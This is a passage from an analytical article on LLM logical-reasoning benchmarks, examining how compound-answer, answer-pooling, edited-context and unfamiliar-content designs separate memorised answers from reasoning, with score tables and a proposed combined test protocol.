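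The full answer is A, C, D and E. Liu and colleagues call the method valid by construction, because the correct set follows automatically from the original answer.

This guarantee depends on what "not true" means. Statement IV, that anyone with some keyboarding skills can write essays on a word processor, doesn't follow from the context, but the context doesn't contradict it either. It would be true if everyone who could type had also learned the word processor. A solver who takes "IV is not true" literally therefore can't accept option D or, for the same reason, A or E. That leaves only C, which LogiHard would score as a failure. The intended reading is presumably "IV does not follow", and Claude Opus 4.6 used that reading in one of the paper's examples and got the full answer.

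Best-answer questions cause a different problem. In one, a scholar notes that ethnic groups who don't smoke or drink live 5 to 10 years less than those who do, and concludes that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan. The task is to find what most effectively challenges this conclusion. Statement II is that the abstaining groups have a monotonous, very high-calorie diet, and statement III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of the two deadliest cancers. Claude judged that both challenge the argument, II more effectively, so it rejected the option "not III and not IV".

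LogiHard scores that option as correct because II was the exam's only correct answer. But Liu and colleagues agree in their analysis that III challenges the argument. By their own account, Claude was right to reject the option, yet they present its answer as a typical failure.

### How models and people did on the compound questions

To choose difficult questions, Liu and colleagues had one of the models, Kimi-k2.5, write out its reasoning on the whole collection. They scored each question on nine features of that reasoning, such as backtracking and the number of deductive steps, and kept the 2,000 highest-scoring questions. They converted 539 of these into compound questions and left the other 1,461 unchanged. All twelve models did much worse on the compound questions.

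| Test-taker | Ordinary hard questions (%) | Compound hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 69.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8 | 26.7 |
| o3 | 62.8 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 51.7 | 5.0 |
| Thirty graduate-level volunteers | 84.0 | 79.5 |

The models lost 26 to 56 points, though the abstract gives 31 to 56. These losses compare scores on two sets of questions that don't overlap, ordinary and compound, while a replacement drop compares scores on the same questions. An adaptive program also chose up to about 60 questions from each set for each model, based on that model's previous answers. With 60 questions, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so most of the differences between models on the compound questions are uncertain.

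Liu and colleagues prefer to compare estimates of ability, θ, which take each question's difficulty into account:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On average, θ was 1.90 lower on the compound questions. But Liu and colleagues set c to one divided by the number of options (17% for six options), which suits a question with one correct option. Someone guessing a set of options from those six has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possibilities, so the chance of guessing correctly is only 1.6%.

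The error makes the models look weaker than they are, because the formula treats too many of their correct answers as lucky guesses. For a model that gets 25% of such questions right, with a = 1.6, the formula puts θ at 1.37 below the question's difficulty. With the lower guessing rate, θ would be only 0.73 below.

The volunteers lost only 4.5 points, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness is specific to machines. But the volunteers answered a fixed set of 30 questions in both forms, while the models answered questions chosen for them. Anyone who saw the ordinary version first had already worked out which statement was correct and could reuse that answer. Giving the models the same 30 questions would make the comparison fairer.

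### Reasoning, or listing every correct option?

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in 408 failures into types, and a single failure could involve several types. Only 86 failures (21%) involved a misunderstanding of the logic, while 367 (90%) involved a mistake in turning judgements about the four statements into a complete set of options. In 58% of all answers to compound questions, the model stopped after one or two correct options even though it had identified others in its written reasoning.

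One example concerns five cars, each banned from the road on a different weekday. Claude correctly worked out that today must be Thursday, which made statement I the only true one. It noted that "not III" and "not IV" were also true, but selected just the option "only I". Liu and colleagues blame this on training with single-answer questions. Claude's explanation was that the question asked which statements were definitely correct, and "only I" answers that completely.

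Selecting every correct option is difficult even without compound statements. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on *SATA-BENCH*, a set of 1,604 select-all-that-apply questions on subjects such as news, law and biomedicine. The best model, o3, found the exact set only 41.8% of the time, although 87.5% of the options it chose were correct. Most models chose too few options. Telling three models how many options were correct raised their average score from 33.0% to 54.0%.

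People without expertise in the subjects got only 17.9% of the SATA-BENCH questions exactly right, so they aren't always better than models at this kind of task. But these questions are very different from LogiHard's. They average about 2,500 words, which probably made them tiring for people.

On LogiHard, accuracy was 12.4% when two or more options were correct and only 31.2% when exactly one was, so the need to list several options doesn't explain all of the losses. The models weren't told how many options to select, so some may have added wrong ones. Others may have misjudged the compound statements or interpreted "not" differently from the scoring rule.

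Small errors also add up when every option has to be right. If a model judged each of six options correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Several of the models scored close to that. The large losses therefore don't show that the models failed to reason on the original questions. In most of the failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the models had judged the original statements correctly.

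A high score on the compound questions wouldn't prove that a model had reasoned from the context either. Liu and colleagues argue that memorising the original answer gives no advantage, because that answer is no longer one of the options. But its text still appears as one of the statements. A model that had memorised the sentence about essays and keyboarding skills as the correct answer could recognise it in statement II, treat the other three statements as false, and work out all six options without using the passage.

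## Which test designs separate shortcuts from reasoning better?

A good test changes the answer a shortcut would give without making the reasoning harder or easier. Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers" also makes the reasoning harder, because the solver has to reject every other option. Other designs mix the options of several questions, change the context, use unfamiliar content or hide the options.

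### Pooling the options of several questions

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combine all the options from several questions about the same passage into one shuffled list. The model must match each question with an answer from the list and may use each option only once. This method, called answer pooling, needs no new questions or options.

Pooling makes blind guessing almost hopeless. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20. For N questions and M options, the chance of guessing the whole group correctly is:

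(M − N)! / M! = 15! / 20! = 1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about 1 in 1.9 million

When the same five questions each have their own four options, the chance is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

Eltahir and colleagues argue that ordinary multiple choice rewards a model for picking the least implausible of four options. In the pooled version, the model chooses from a list that also includes the answers to other questions. A model that recognises the right answer should find it in either list. They therefore define the elimination credit as a model's ordinary accuracy minus its pooled accuracy on the same questions.

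The test used QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, excluding the half that at least two of three models could answer without the article. The table shows seven of the eleven models. All eleven answered without first writing out their reasoning, or with as little of it as the model allowed.

| Model | Own four options (%) | Pool of 20 (%) | Elimination credit (points) | Unrelated pool (%) |
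|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 3.2 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6 | 87.3 | 4.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3 | 74.6 | 11.7 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 13.7 | 90.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 20.4 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 14.8 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 23.7 | 76.1 |

The credit ranged from 0.03 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect accuracy, and was generally largest for the weakest models. It also changed some rankings. For example, gpt-oss-120b beat Gemma 3 12B on the ordinary questions but scored lower than it on the pooled ones.

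The last column is a control for the pooled prompt's greater length and complexity, which could lower scores by themselves. Eltahir and colleagues replaced every wrong option in the pool with a correct answer from another group of questions, keeping the list the same length. All eleven models did at least as well as on the ordinary questions, and the researchers conclude that the format does not reduce accuracy. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the unrelated options were also much easier to reject, and a large gain from easier options could hide a small loss from the format. Comparing the unrelated pool with ordinary four-option questions that also had unrelated distractors would show whether the format itself lowers accuracy.

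The name "elimination credit" can also mislead. In the earlier signal-detection example, a solver that picks the option with the strongest support is right 82.3% of the time against three distractors. If pooling adds four equally tempting distractors, its accuracy falls to 71.1%. The solver would then have an elimination credit of about 11 points only because there are more distractors it could mistake for the answer.

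The extra options seem to explain most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's loss in accuracy. It lost most of its points by choosing an option that belonged to another question. When it chose one of a question's own four options from the pool, it was right 90.2% of the time, close to its ordinary accuracy of 91.6%.

### What pooling leaves in place

Pooling changes the answer letters, so memorising only the letters no longer helps a model, but a model that has memorised the correct sentence can still find it in the list. Eltahir and colleagues argue that models can still recognise a correct answer after pooling, and their argument applies equally to answers recognised from training data and answers worked out from the passage.

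Pooling didn't make the models rely more on the passage either. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passage, models lost 56% of their accuracy on ordinary QuALITY questions and 49% on the pooled ones. On RACE, the losses were 43% and 37%. Without the passage, the models still answered roughly 30% of the pooled QuALITY questions correctly.

One reason may be that the options are easy to sort by question. With the passage present, the models chose one of the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A model that can tell which options belong to which question can guess among those four and get 25% right, so its chance of getting all five questions right is again about 1 in 1,000. The chance is 1 in 1.9 million only for a guesser that can't sort the options.

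Pooling also causes problems for deductive questions. If two questions about the same passage both ask what must be true, the correct answer to each is also a correct answer to the other. Eltahir and colleagues used three models to look for such overlaps and flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions, but they didn't have people check the flagged questions. Most ReClor questions are the only one about their passage, so there are often no other answers to pool.

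### Deleting answers from the pool

Eltahir and colleagues also deleted two of the five correct answers from each QuALITY pool and told the models to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing. They then gave the models the same questions separately, each with three wrong options. In one version the models could again write "none", and in another the list also included "none" as an option. The table shows how often models gave a wrong answer when the correct one was missing.

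| Model | Pool, may write "none" (%) | Separate questions, may write "none" (%) | Separate questions, printed none option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8 | 30.0 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3 | 77.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 97.5 | 45.7 |

Printing the none option greatly changed Qwen3-8B's results, although the three wrong options were the same. It also made ten of the eleven models reject more questions whose correct answer was listed than they had rejected in the pool. Qwen3-32B's rate of these mistaken rejections rose from 0% to 10.9%. A model's ability to notice a missing answer therefore depends heavily on how the test lets it report one.

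Accuracy on answerable questions was a poor predictor of how often a model would answer unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of the answerable pooled questions right, but Flash answered 27.8% of the unanswerable ones and Flash-Lite answered 69.8%.

### Changing the context and keeping the options

A more direct test of whether a model uses the context is to change the context so that a former distractor becomes correct. The four options stay exactly the same. Suppose they are:

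- A. If the lamp is on, the valve is open.
- B. If the valve is open, the lamp is on.
- C. If the lamp is on, the valve is closed.
- D. If the lamp is off, the valve is open.

Each of these contexts makes a different option the only one that must be true:

| Context | Correct option |
|---|---|
| If the lamp is on, the pump is running. If the pump is running, the valve is open. | A |
| If the valve is open, the pump is running. If the pump is running, the lamp is on. | B |
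| If the lamp is on, the pump is running. If the pump is running, the valve is closed. | C |
| If the lamp is off, the pump is running. If the pump is running, the valve is open. | D |

All four cases require chaining two "if" statements, so the reasoning is about equally hard. A solver that ignores the context and always gives the same answer gets exactly one of the four right, whichever option it picks.

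The edits can introduce new shortcuts, though. The word "closed" appears only in option C and the third context, so a model could match the two without following the argument. The contexts for A and B avoid this problem because they use the same words, but the lamp comes first in one and last in the other, just as in the options. Swapping the order of the two sentences in some contexts would remove this clue without changing what follows from them.

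In *CLOMO*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2023) created 1,000 edits of this kind for exam-style arguments. For each question, one of ten annotators chose a wrong option and edited the passage until that option did what the question asked, such as weakening the argument. Five others checked the edits and returned any that failed. A logic expert then reviewed a random sample of 30 and confirmed 28.

In one of the original arguments, the conclusion is that a country will have to import grain, because people are eating more meat and it takes several pounds of grain to produce a pound of meat. The option that weakens this argument is that importing meat is cheaper than importing grain. In the edited version, the country is short of meat, and the conclusion is that it will import meat. The cost comparison no longer weakens the argument, but a former distractor now does: people eat about the same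 amount of meat at every income level.

Huang and colleagues used the edits to test how well models could write similar ones, so they report no scores for answering the original questions with edited passages. Anyone using the dataset to measure this would need to check the answer options further. The annotators confirmed that the new answer fitted the edited argument, but the paper describes no separate check that the old answer no longer worked or that the other two options were still wrong. In the meat example, the new answer arguably weakened the original argument too, since eating habits that don't depend on income would undermine any prediction based on rising incomes.

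*DeltaLogic* (2026) turns existing reasoning problems into short episodes in which a small change to the premises may require the model to update its answer. Some small language models kept the old answer, others switched to "uncertain", and some mostly updated correctly but occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same. A model that keeps its old answer may be sticking to what it has just concluded, so this failure doesn't show that it remembered an answer from training. Presenting the edited problem in a new conversation would distinguish these explanations.

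Automatic editing is easier for factual questions than for deductive ones. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a passage so that it supports a different answer, replacing the old answer wherever it appears. This works for a name or a date, but the correct option in a deductive question often doesn't appear in the context, so there would be nothing to replace.

Researchers also need to know how many answers change when the correct answer stays the same. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) made edits that shouldn't affect the correct answer. Most models' average accuracy barely changed, but many individual answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An edited-context test should therefore include some contexts with new wording but the same correct answer.

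### Changing the question instead

Another approach keeps the passage and the options the same but asks several questions about them. *Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) contains 4,533 questions about 1,313 short stories, each with four possible endings. In one story, Cindy puts a fence around her vegetables to keep out groundhogs. For a question about what would happen if there were other hungry animals, the best ending is that something was still eating the vegetables. For a question about the most positive outcome for her crops, it is a good harvest.

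Ashida and Sugawara trained the language model DeBERTa-large on this dataset and on RACE separately, hiding different parts of the input each time.

| Input | Possible Stories (%) | RACE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| Question and options | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| Passage and options | 33.4 | 69.8 |
| Options only | 29.1 | 46.6 |

Sharing the options between questions brought the options-only score close to chance, as intended. But hiding the story lowered the model's score by only two points, because the question and options usually contained enough information. One of the crowdworkers who wrote the questions said it was practically impossible to make them depend on the story. This is a serious weakness in a test of logical reasoning from a passage, so changing the passage is the better choice.

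Kawabata and Sugawara used the same idea in their ReClor sub-questions, where up to four questions share the same four reasons as answer options. Training UnifiedQA-v2, a three-billion-parameter model, on ordinary ReClor questions raised its accuracy on the main questions from 45.5% to 66.8% but lowered its accuracy on the sub-questions from 47.9% to 25.3%. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that the trained model relied on superficial features of the options, which don't help when several questions share the same options. The drop isn't proof of shortcuts, because training on one format may also have made the model worse at another, but it does show that a large gain on ReClor doesn't necessarily carry over to other questions about the same arguments.

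### Removing help from prior knowledge

In the keyboarding question, the correct answer is also true in everyday life, so everyday knowledge can help the model choose it. A test can prevent this by using content the model has no useful knowledge about.

In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with logical formulas and use a computer program to check which options follow from them. They then replace each variable with an unrelated everyday sentence, so that knowledge of the subject matter doesn't help to decide what follows. For instance, a context might state that if a dog is asleep on a beach, then a committee has published its report.

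OpenAI's o1-preview scored 51.3%, and every other model scored below 36%. Four graduate students averaged 86.7% on 60 questions. The gap is large, but o1-preview answered only 40 questions, which gives its score a margin of error of about 15 points. Chung and colleagues also accepted only students who had scored above 80% on symbolic versions of such problems.

Unfamiliar content also makes the task harder. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the problems as symbols instead of sentences, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 39.1%. With three solved examples, the gap was wider, at 27.2% for sentences and 38.1% for symbols. The logic was the same in both formats, so some of the errors on DivLogicEval come from reading strange sentences. A low DivLogicEval score alone therefore can't show that a model's success on ReClor came from prior knowledge.

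Chung and colleagues tried to compare the benchmarks more directly by telling GPT-3.5 to answer without logical reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on DivLogicEval but rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor. They take this as a sign that ReClor depends less on logic. However, the changes are small, and a model may not be able to stop reasoning when told to.

A fairer comparison uses the same problem with familiar and unfamiliar content. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the replacements consistent, so parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order. Models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options.

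| Model | Real documents (%) | Fictitious documents (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 |

These averages include questions whose answers didn't change and questions that couldn't be answered from the document. On reasoning questions whose answers did change, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. The largest drop for any model and type of question was 15.7 points. More reasoning didn't help GPT-OSS-20B, which lost 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort.

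Familiarity clearly affects accuracy, but the models keep most of their accuracy without it. Memorised answers alone may not explain the drop. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points on the reasoning questions, but it also fell by an average of 5.5 points on questions whose changed answers were stated outright in the document. Either the models had partly answered the real versions from memory, or invented names are harder to read and copy.

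Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether models gave the real answer to a question about a fictitious document. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to the reasoning questions were the real answer, and they conclude that direct recall isn't the main cause of the errors. But this is little evidence of how the models answered the original questions, because if every name in a document is new, nothing in it can trigger the memory of the real answer.

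Documents that mix real and fictitious details are better for detecting such recall. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards 50% and partly recovered above that. They suggest that facts in the partly altered documents conflicted with what the models had learned about the remaining names. *FaithEval* creates this conflict deliberately. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests that includes *FaithEval*, some *FaithEval* passages contradict well-known facts, for example by stating that wood is magnetic. A model that answers from general knowledge then gives a different answer from one that follows the passage.

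### Withholding the options

Leaving out the answer options prevents a model from recognising the correct one in a list. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a model only the question, let it write its own answer and have another language model decide whether that answer matches a reference answer. They found that multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with human grading, as did the verdicts of a model that graded without a reference answer. Switching to answer matching significantly changed the ranking of several models.

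Matching works well when the reference answer is short and unique. Tighidet and colleagues had a language model check any answer that wasn't identical to the reference, and its judgments agreed with human judgments on all 200 randomly sampled examples.

Many logical reasoning questions, such as those about weakening an argument, have no unique answer, so a grader with a single reference answer would reject other good answers. Even strict deduction allows many correct conclusions. In the keyboarding question, a model could validly conclude from the context that anyone who can use a computer has keyboarding skills, but this doesn't match the reference answer about writing essays. Without the list of options, a "which of the following" question doesn't specify which conclusion the examiner has in mind.

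Having the model reason before giving it the options, as Raman and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because the question alone still doesn't indicate which conclusion to look for. Rewriting the question can solve it for deductions. In the lamp and valve example, a researcher could ask, "The lamp is on. Is the valve open, is it closed, or is it impossible to tell?" The correct answers for the four contexts in the table are then "open", "impossible to tell", "closed" and "impossible to tell". This tests the same conditionals without a list of conclusions to recognise, although a model that guesses now has a one-in-three chance of being right. Questions about the strongest or weakest argument have no equally simple rewrite, and a grader would have to judge each answer on its merits.

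### A combined protocol

Editing the context and replacing the answer work well together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A model that has memorised the original answer may detect that it is missing from the options and choose the none option, but it will be wrong if the context has changed. Editing the context alone doesn't test whether a model can recognise that no option is correct.

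The lamp example's original context, for A, and edited context, for B, show how a combined test could work. The researcher pairs each context with three versions of the list: the full list, one with the none option in place of A, and one with it in place of B.

| Context | Full list | None option replaces A | None option replaces B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | none | A |
| Edited | B | B | none |

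The table gives the correct answer for each of the six conditions. Each altered list appears with both contexts, but the none option is correct in only one. The wording of the list is therefore not enough to determine whether the none option is correct.

Here is how a researcher could run the test:

1. Start with deductive questions, and edit each context so that a different option becomes the only correct one. Keep the length and the number of reasoning steps about the same. Add some contexts with new wording but the same answer, to measure how often answers change for no good reason.
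2. Have at least three people solve each version without seeing the intended answer. They should be able to report that no option is correct or that several are, as Ashida and Sugawara's checkers could. Discard the whole set if most of them disagree with the intended answer to any version.
3. Give the model each version in a new conversation, with the options in random order. Use the same instruction every time, including a sentence saying that a none option may appear and may be right or wrong. Repeat every version several times.
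4. Give the same questions to other people, but let each person see only one version of any question, so that nobody can reuse an earlier answer as the LogiHard volunteers could.
5. Report the six scores separately, since an overall average would depend on how often the none option is correct. Also report how often the model gets all six versions of a question right.

The last of these figures needs a human baseline for comparison. On Possible Stories, people answered 92.5% of individual questions correctly, but they got every question right for only 76.5% of the stories. Someone who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six versions right only 74% of the time.

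The next table shows the expected scores for four kinds of solver. The imperfect reasoner is the one from the signal-detection example, with a threshold of 1. The recogniser picks A whenever A is in the list and otherwise guesses. The always-none responder picks the none option if there is one and otherwise guesses.

| Condition | Perfect reasoner (%) | Imperfect reasoner (%) | Recogniser (%) | Always-none responder (%) |
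|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original context, full list | 100 | 82 | 100 | 25 |
| Original context, none replaces A | 100 | 60 | 25 | 100 |
| Original context, none replaces B | 100 | 79 | 100 | 0 |
| Edited context, full list | 100 | 82 | 0 | 25 |
| Edited context, none replaces A | 100 | 79 | 25 | 0 |
| Edited context, none replaces B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

An ordinary answer-replacement test uses only the first two rows. In that test, the imperfect reasoner and the recogniser both lose accuracy, and the cause can't be identified from the drop alone. The edited context distinguishes them because the imperfect reasoner does equally well with both contexts, while the recogniser averages 75% with the original and 8% with the edited one. A recogniser that chooses the none option whenever A is missing is even easier to spot, since it gets all three original versions right and all three edited versions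 wrong.

The edited context will probably be more informative for the strongest models. Ku found that large models got 97% to 99% of LSAT questions right whether they had no special instructions, were told to act as an expert or had to answer in a fixed format. Because these scores are so close to 100%, the original questions can hardly distinguish between these models.

Average accuracy can still mislead. Suppose a model ignores the context and prefers A on half of the questions and B on the other half. With the full list, it scores 50% in both contexts, as a mediocre reasoner might. But it never gets the same question right in both, whereas a reasoner with the same scores and independent errors would do so on a quarter of the questions.

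Some mixtures would remain impossible to tell apart:

- **Memory and reasoning on the same questions.** A model may remember the original answers and also be able to derive them. It scores 100% in all six conditions, just like a model that has never seen the questions. The test shows that it can reason from the context, but not how it answered the originals.
- **Weak elimination and reluctance to choose "none".** Both lower the scores where the none option is correct and can leave the others almost unchanged. Different instructions or a few solved examples might shift the reluctance, but they could also affect how carefully the model checks the options.
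- **Reasoning and a shallow use of the context.** If every edit follows the same pattern, a model may learn to match the order of words in the context with the order in the options. It would then get every version right without following the argument.

The model's written reasoning may help with some of these. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that final-answer accuracy can never be enough, and that researchers should also check whether the intermediate steps are valid and whether the model used them to reach its answer. If a model correctly rejects every distractor in writing and then picks one anyway, the error doesn't come from weak elimination. Memorization is harder to detect this way, because a model that remembers an answer can still write a valid argument for it.
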